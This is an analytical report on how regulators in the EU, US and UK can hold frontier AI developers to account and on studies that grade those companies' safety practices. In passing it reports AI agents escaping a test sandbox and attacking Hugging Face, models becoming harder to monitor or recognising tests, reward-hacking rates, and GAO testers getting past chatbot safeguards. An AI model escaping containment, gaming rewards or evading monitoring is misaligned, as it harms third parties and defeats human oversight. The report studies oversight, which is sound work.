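Other states can use the second approach without passing a frontier AI law. After the July attack, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that the company may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

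## What the European Union, Washington and other governments can require

California has to persuade a judge before it can make OpenAI pay or change anything. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine an AI company without going to court first, though the company can appeal to the EU's courts. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from the developers of frontier models, test the models and restrict their sale, but by early December it had only asked questions. The US federal government still relies mostly on voluntary agreements, and the state laws with the strongest audit requirements have not taken effect yet.

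### What the AI Act requires of frontier models

The EU AI Act calls the most powerful models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. According to guidance from the European Commission, a developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model. SB 53 requires no such notice.

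The developer must also evaluate the model, try to attack it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The risks covered include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to a Commission press release copied in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

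Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta had not signed as of May 2026 (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and the Commission has said it will ask such companies more questions.

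The Code matters most for outside evaluation, because the Act requires developers of very capable models to carry out evaluations and adversarial testing but doesn't say that an outsider has to do them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, simplified the law somewhat when she told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges these developers to have external experts test their models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The commitment to use outsiders comes from the Code, whose signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as running their own tests, unless the new model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

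Both exceptions are sensible, but the company applies them first and the Commission can only disagree later. The company also chooses the evaluator. It promises only to have the model tested, which is much less than an audit of whether the company follows its own rules. An evaluator could do everything the Code requires and still not know that the company had ignored a security alert.

### Documents, tests, recalls and fines

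The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can start by requesting the safety records that the AI Act requires a developer to keep. Under *Article 91* of the Act, it can also request any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. This could include the logs and messages that show who saw an alert and what they decided, which is more than most of OpenAI's outside assessors can read.

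The Commission can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission's panel of scientific advisers can prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert. This is the closest any government has come to a right to inspect a frontier model. An evaluation is better suited to finding out what a model can do than how managers behaved, so the documents would probably be more useful in a case like the Hugging Face attack.

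*Article 93* gives the European Commission the strongest powers. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold talks with the company, and if the company offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. If the Commission had made OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts binding in this way, OpenAI could have been fined for responding too slowly in September.

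A developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to launch a model. The Commission could in principle intervene before a launch, since it should already know that the model exists, but it would have to gather evidence and act while the company was still preparing the release. A recall is also of little use once people have downloaded a model's weights.

A company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently ignores any of these requests, gives misleading information or breaks the Act's rules. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

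A developer with a turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year could be fined up to 3% of that, or €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could have to pay more than €9 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum for one violation would be $1 million for Alphabet or the first developer, and the start-up would be too small to face the penalty.

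The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, so it can rise during a slow investigation. If the €20 billion company doubled its sales while the Commission was deciding, the maximum would rise to €1.2 billion. A company growing that fast might still find the fine bearable, in which case losing access to the European market would be the more serious threat.

### From the first questions to a planned investigation

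The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests before then.

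Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission said it had written to more than thirty companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and the Commission asked them about copyright. It sent separate requests about safety, but hasn't said how many companies received those, or which ones.

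The safety questions were well chosen. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that they covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. They also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these were insufficient.

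| Date (2026) | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Gained its enforcement powers |
| 24 August | Sent its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | Said publicly that it could restrict or recall models |
| 9 October | Called a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control |
| 6 November | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about specific incidents |
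| 24 November | Received their replies |
| Early December | Was still assessing the replies; planned formal proceedings, according to unnamed sources |

The harshest statement came in September, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He also mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases, but none followed.

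In the November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the two companies had changed since. According to a report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The companies may have failed to report these cases when they should have, or judged them not serious enough to report. They may also not have noticed them in time, as happened with OpenAI and the Medicare portal. Virkkunen suggested that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

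The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Neither company immediately commented.

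Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and a fine could be years away. Under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months of the law taking effect, but did not fine the company until December 2025, about two years later. That fine was €120 million. Christoph points out that none of the early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year.

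### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic could have a good defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although it does apply to tests under real-world conditions. Lawyers told Euronews that the July attack and Anthropic's breaches therefore fall outside the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and the breakout affects the EU market.

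The official's argument is reasonable as policy, but it seems a strained reading of the exemption. Companies normally set up real-world tests on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents in a sandbox.

Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing a frontier model as well as those of selling it. The duty to address development risks would mean little if the exemption covered everything a company did before launch. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might use this argument and treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

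This argument also has a weak point, because the duties in Article 55 fall on companies that put a model on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in Europe in July, it would find it much harder to claim that Sol was still in pre-market research. The Commission might then have a case, but only about the agents that ran on Sol.

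The courts would make the final decision. If the Commission loses on this point, the EU would have to amend the Act before it could hold anyone responsible for an escape like the one in July. SB 53 has a similar gap. The lawmakers who wrote the two laws assumed that a model becomes dangerous mainly when the public can use it.

### A small team with a large job

The Commission announced a new enforcement team of 38 people just before its powers took effect, McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Agence Europe had earlier reported that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. METR needed extensive data and interviews to review one question at Anthropic, so a team of 38 couldn't investigate many companies in that depth at once. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose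 models by 2030.

The Commission has set up an online tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing. The whistleblower tool could partly make up for the staff shortage, because one engineer who knows about an ignored alert can save investigators weeks of reading.

In November several civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how it got its test results.

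Politics may matter as much as staffing. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and a case against OpenAI and Anthropic would target two of the most important. The Commission will have to consider what a fine might cost Europe in trade, though it hasn't said that such pressure influences its decisions.

### Promises and inquiries in Washington

Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four steps include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to press reports from the signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

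The accord still goes further than the promises of 2023, which did not include an auditor. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its agreements with outside assessors in November, so it may have had some effect. But if a signatory hires a friendly auditor, or gives a good one very little to read, the government can't use the accord to make it do better.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against companies that deceive the public. That might include a company that announced a proper outside audit and didn't have one. The FTC can demand documents and testimony. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. At that time it had announced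 no case against Anthropic or OpenAI.

Federal testing before release also depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's staff can find a flaw and ask the developer to fix it, but they can't require a company to share a model or to delay its release while they finish testing.

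Congress could change this. One bill would make independent audits mandatory. A proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 went further, and would have barred companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. They may find more support in the next one. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Trump could still veto any bill that Congress passes.

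### State laws that have yet to take effect

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. California dropped a similar requirement, so Illinois will be the first to find out whether enough qualified auditors exist. Estimates by Brundage and colleagues suggest 2028 is realistic, at least for the most basic kind of audit. The law's value will depend on how much access the auditors get.

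New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days for such reports. Hochul's office put the maximum penalty under the New York law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

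Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 began as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. Its first draft offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This would have rewarded companies for getting certified, but might also have protected a company whose certifier missed a problem. The version of AB 1405 that legislators debated in 2025 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

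These measures could work well together. A register gives auditors a reputation to lose, and a legal duty in Illinois would give companies a reason to hire an auditor. A large developer is also unlikely to commission a separate audit for every state, so a good audit for Illinois could inform the public everywhere if the company has to publish it.

The federal government may try to prevent this. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but years of litigation could make companies less sure they have to prepare for those laws.

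### What the UK institute can and can't do

The UK's AI Security Institute may be the most experienced government tester of frontier models. It can examine how well a model carries out cyberattacks, how much it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how it behaves when working on its own, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. Companies sometimes give the institute versions with the safety filters turned off that ordinary customers can't get.

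But UK law doesn't require developers to submit a model to the institute, wait for its test results or act on them, so the institute can't stop a launch. It got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release and got worrying results, but there is no sign that they affected the launch.

The institute's defenders can argue that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. This is probably partly true, because engineers who fear a fine will talk only with a lawyer present. The arrangement works for flaws that a company is happy to fix, but it doesn't help when the tester thinks the launch should wait and the company disagrees.

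### Light rules or binding ones

Supporters of light rules worry that the law will be out of date before it takes effect. The EU agreed on its AI Act when chatbots were the main concern, and two years later its lawyers are arguing over whether it covers agents that escape from a test. A binding rule can also lock in the wrong requirement. If a law had required models in 2024 to pass a certain set of biology questions, companies might still be training models to pass them.

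They also point out that the science of testing is immature. Apollo Research, for instance, declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. A mandatory audit might therefore give a company a certificate that means very little but that it can show to a court.

They also complain that the rules conflict. A company whose agents break into another company's servers may have 15 days to tell California, 72 hours to tell New York and, under the EU's Code of Practice, five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach. Each defines a reportable incident differently. OpenAI or Google can afford the lawyers, but a smaller rival may not.

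The case for binding rules rests largely on how companies have handled their voluntary commitments. Google published safety results late, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop, and the "employee-like access" Altman offered became a list of approved contacts. Binding rules would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because the law can make competitors pause too.

The complaint that state laws conflict is a good reason for Congress to pass one national law rather than have no law at all. The objection that tests are immature is more serious, but it applies much more to some rules than to others. Lawmakers would be unwise to set a legal pass mark for deception when nobody knows how to measure it. But governments don't need better science to adopt the rules that would have been most useful in July, which would require companies to report a break-in within days, keep their records,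 let an inspector read them and protect staff who talk to that inspector.

The table compares what governments can do with what they had done by early December 2026.

| Power | Who has it | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The European Commission; the FTC; state attorneys general | The Commission, since August; California and other states, by subpoena. The FTC is investigating |
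| Test a model without the developer's consent | The European Commission | Nobody, as far as is publicly known. The British and American institutes test by agreement |
| Require an independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Nobody yet |
| Delay, restrict or withdraw a model | The European Commission; a court, by injunction | Nobody. California and other states have asked courts to order changes at OpenAI |
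| Impose a penalty | The European Commission; courts, in cases brought by states; New York's law adds penalties from 2027 | Nobody, for the launches and incidents described here |

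## Studies that compare companies

Since no government has yet imposed a penalty in these cases, companies mostly decide for themselves what to do when an outsider finds a problem. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how well companies behave. Some grade companies' written promises, while others look at what companies disclose or do, and a company can score well on one measure and badly on another.

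### How often companies act on outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, is the most direct attempt to find out whether companies act on outsiders' warnings. Harvard's Belfer Center published it on 18 November 2026. The paper collects 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

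Casper and his co-authors kept 211 adverse, empirical findings about identifiable models or developers. Each had to point to a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks, which makes the sample hard for companies to dismiss. Of these findings, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a public response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the finding, and the company had to have published and explicitly attributed it. They found such a response to 25 findings and none to the other 154 (86.0%).

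Suppose a university team reports that a type of prompt gets past a model's filters for biological weapons. If the company writes that it has added a filter against that attack, this should count. A statement that its next model has stronger safeguards wouldn't count, even if the team's report prompted the work, because the company hasn't attributed the change to the report. A rebuttal wouldn't count either, because a company that shows a finding to be wrong has nothing to mitigate.

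Governments did little more with the findings than companies did. The Belfer Center study found some documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. This is partly because, for most of the period, few governments had a binding rule to apply.

### What the 86% shows

Some companies fix problems privately, as OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research it had done. If a company does this and publishes nothing, the researchers have no response to record, so the figure doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of the significant findings.

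Companies had publicly answered 25 of the 179 significant findings. To have answered most of them, meaning at least 90, they would need to have fixed another 65 without disclosing it, or 42% of the remaining 154. To have answered three quarters, they would need 110 undisclosed fixes, or 71% of the 154.

Sixty-five is a plausible number. A company that reads about a new jailbreak has good reasons to block it, and often can. But other findings have no quick fix, for instance that a model can recognise a test, an ability no filter can remove. Nobody outside the companies has the information to say which kind is more common among the 154.

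The count may also be unfair to companies in other ways. Academics often test a public product and publish without telling its maker, so companies might never have seen some of the findings. Companies also had little time to respond to the reports from summer 2026. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a response was proportionate.

The 25 documented responses, however, are the company's own accounts of what it changed, not verified repairs. The company may be wrong about whether a change worked.

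The study still bears on accountability, because outsiders can't retest a repair they can't see. A hospital choosing a model can't find out whether the version it wants to buy still has the flaw. Outsiders also can't tell a company that quietly fixes everything from one that fixes nothing, so the careful company gets no credit for its repairs.

AI companies could publish much more without helping attackers. When software companies fix a security flaw, they commonly issue an advisory that lists the affected versions and thanks the person who reported the flaw, but leaves out the details an attacker would need. An AI company that did the same would meet the study's definition of a response, and the outsider who reported the flaw could test whether the fix works.

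### What happens to findings in other industries

Casper and his co-authors also compare the accountability structures at evaluation organisations with those at oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that five formal mechanisms, inspired by those industries, could make AI companies respond more consistently. These are access (someone has a right to look), response (the company has to answer), remediation (the company has to repair the fault), verification (someone checks the repair) and follow-up (someone comes back later).

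Evaluators of AI models mostly lack all five. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a practice that "relies on the goodwill" of a few valuable companies, which invite or pay an evaluator and control the terms either way. Brundage and colleagues likewise found that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

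Two American examples show that a duty to respond can be very effective even when the overseer can't order a repair. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't make anyone follow its advice. It publishes its recommendations and tracks the replies, and federal law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to answer in writing. In finance, the board that inspects auditors keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for a year, then publishes them if the firm hasn't dealt with them. The auditing arrangement would suit AI companies that fear leaks, since they could keep a weakness secret as long as they were fixing it.

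The comparison has limits, because tests of AI models are much less mature than drug trials. A law that forced companies to act on every adverse finding would make them act on some mistaken ones. A duty to reply would avoid most of this problem, because the company could explain why a finding was mistaken.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, whereas the Belfer Center study starts from what evaluators found. The institute's staff collected company documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

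Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), then averaged them within each area and across the areas.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
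|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The three tiers in the table are more trustworthy than the companies' individual grades. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, but its grade is listed as a C+ in one sentence of the index. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how many experts graded an area or how far apart their grades were. With a panel of seven at most, one strict or lenient expert could easily change a company's score by more than 0.02 points.

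The experts found gaps in governance even at the top-ranked companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and both scored at or near zero on the later stages of handling a complaint, such as standards for investigating it. The experts thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba with whistleblowers didn't match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that outsiders can't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a launch against its executives' wishes.

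The index also finds that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety evaluations, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers. An earlier edition's evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), reports that outside testers gave their raw data and analyses to Google DeepMind, whose own experts, rather than the testers, rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports.

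*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* tried to trace every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it. Of the 519 that could be traced, 68% were the developer's own. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received money from a developer they helped to evaluate.

One expert on the panel complained that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The point about audits is fair, but "minimal external footprint" seems too harsh, since METR had published three reviews by then.

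The grades also leave out recent events, because the institute stopped collecting evidence more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's C for governance does not reflect the ignored alerts, the two pauses in training, the three dismissals or the agreements with outside assessors. Anthropic's B predates METR's placement inside the company. Grades in the next edition could rise or fall considerably.

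### Scores for written promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, a supporting quotation and a suggested improvement for each company on each criterion. The authors work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks.

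Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. These low scores reflect a demanding standard that was not designed for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, so they also calculated a second, fairer figure. They took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and found that a company matching all of these scores would reach 51%. The typical framework therefore contained only about a third of what companies had, between them, already promised.

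The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Only Anthropic had anything like a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without new science, so it is hard to blame these scores on the immaturity of the field.

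METR found that most frameworks set conditions for halting a launch, but a framework can do this and still leave the company free to carry on. In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say.

Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the promises, so a company that writes a cautious framework and ignores it would outscore one that behaves well but writes little. Companies can also change the text, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its top-scoring framework in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's experts thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", though they still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework.

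### The White House promises, scored in hindsight

In an older study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had done external red teaming. They used these to assess all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, based on what each company had published by the end of 2024.

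OpenAI scored highest (83.3%) and Apple lowest (13%), with an average of 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad, because companies may reasonably keep quiet about their defences. Some of the eleven, such as Salesforce, also mainly build products on other companies' models.

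A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish any, except in the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues see this as a flaw in the commitments themselves, because the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough and let the public verify it.

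A score like this can miss rushed testing. OpenAI ranked first, although the period covered includes May 2024, when it squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. Wang and colleagues wanted every company to control its own evidence, so they excluded press reports and leaks. The Washington Post's account of the tests therefore couldn't affect the result. The indicator for red teaming is also yes-or-no, so it doesn't distinguish a rushed test from a thorough one.

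### How models behave in tests

Researchers can also compare companies by testing their products instead of relying on what the companies say. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's two best models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

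Google did much better on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Two of its Gemini 4 models were the most resistant, and attacks on them succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. The model that cheated so often was a different one, so a company's name alone is a poor guide to how any of its models will behave.

The tracker measures conduct more directly than a policy grade does, but it covers only the conduct of released models. A low rate of cheating doesn't show whether staff stop a test when an alarm goes off. Gray Swan also has ties to two of the companies it tests, which create a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, and OpenAI's model came first on reward hacking. Gray Swan is releasing 12 other benchmarks with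 Nvidia. It says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and nothing suggests that it favoured OpenAI.

### Where the rankings agree, and who made them

| Study | What it measures | Latest evidence | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosure about promises made in 2023 | December 2024 | University researchers | OpenAI first with 83.3%; average 53% |
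| Stelling and colleagues | Written promises | 2025 | SaferAI researchers | Anthropic first with 34%; median 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Promises, disclosure and some conduct | June 2026 | Seven outside experts | Anthropic first with a C+ |
| Belfer Center | Publicly documented conduct after an outside finding | August 2026 | Casper and three co-authors | No documented response to 86% of significant findings |
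| Gray Swan | Behaviour of released models | December 2026 | Gray Swan | The leader depends on the test |

The rankings are fairly consistent about which companies are ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places in the same order a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). All three were also among the six companies that scored at least 60% on the White House commitments. xAI received a failing grade in the latest index and also did badly on reward hacking.

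However, the rankings are not independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to prepare the grades for safety frameworks, although the institute's own experts did the scoring. All three rankings of policies and disclosures also reward companies that publish a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI do, so part of their lead may come from openness rather than caution. In 2026, xAI left the institute's survey unanswered for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, perhaps partly because of missing information.

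Most of the graders also want something from the companies. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for regulation, and its president, Max Tegmark, has complained that American AI companies are regulated less than restaurants, according to Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale*. One indicator in the index is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a position the institute supports. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are two of the 37 indicators, but they reward agreement and cooperation with the grader rather than safety.

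SaferAI based its criteria on a risk-management framework that its own staff helped develop, and some of its people co-wrote the audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Casper co-wrote *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes the limited access and little time that outside evaluators often get. People who thought the companies were doing fine probably wouldn't spend months grading them.

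These views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. Someone who wants strict regulation may well give a C where a more relaxed grader would give a B, but has no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to Google. Money doesn't seem to explain the ranking either. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, was an early backer of the Future of Life Institute, and its index gives xAI an F.

### What the companies say

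Companies have mostly not engaged with the grades. Mediafax reports that when Reuters asked about the December 2025 index, xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply accusing the traditional media of lying, and the seven other companies did not immediately respond. Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) adds that many companies say they are building stronger safeguards into newer models.

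The companies' more general writing contains better objections. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) supports outside evaluation but argues that an evaluation's design determines whether its result is valid. It points out that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot answering questions, which is a poor way to learn what an agent with tools can do. If that is right, some of the findings in the Belfer Center study may not have warranted mitigation. A company that believes this about a particular finding can still say so publicly.

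The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also sees value in outside assessments and recommends them "where appropriate". Like the phrases SaferAI marked down, this wording leaves the company to decide when an outsider should look.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. It got around the safeguards of each within 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. Anthropic made the best-founded objection, replying that the tests covered only a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support a comparison between companies. The GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

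The GAO released its report on the same day as the Belfer Center study. All four companies had responded to the GAO report in writing, which evaluators rarely see. MeriTalk says the replies describe the companies' work to strengthen safeguards. Under the Belfer Center study's rules, a reply would count as a documented response only if it also named a specific change and linked it to the GAO's tests.
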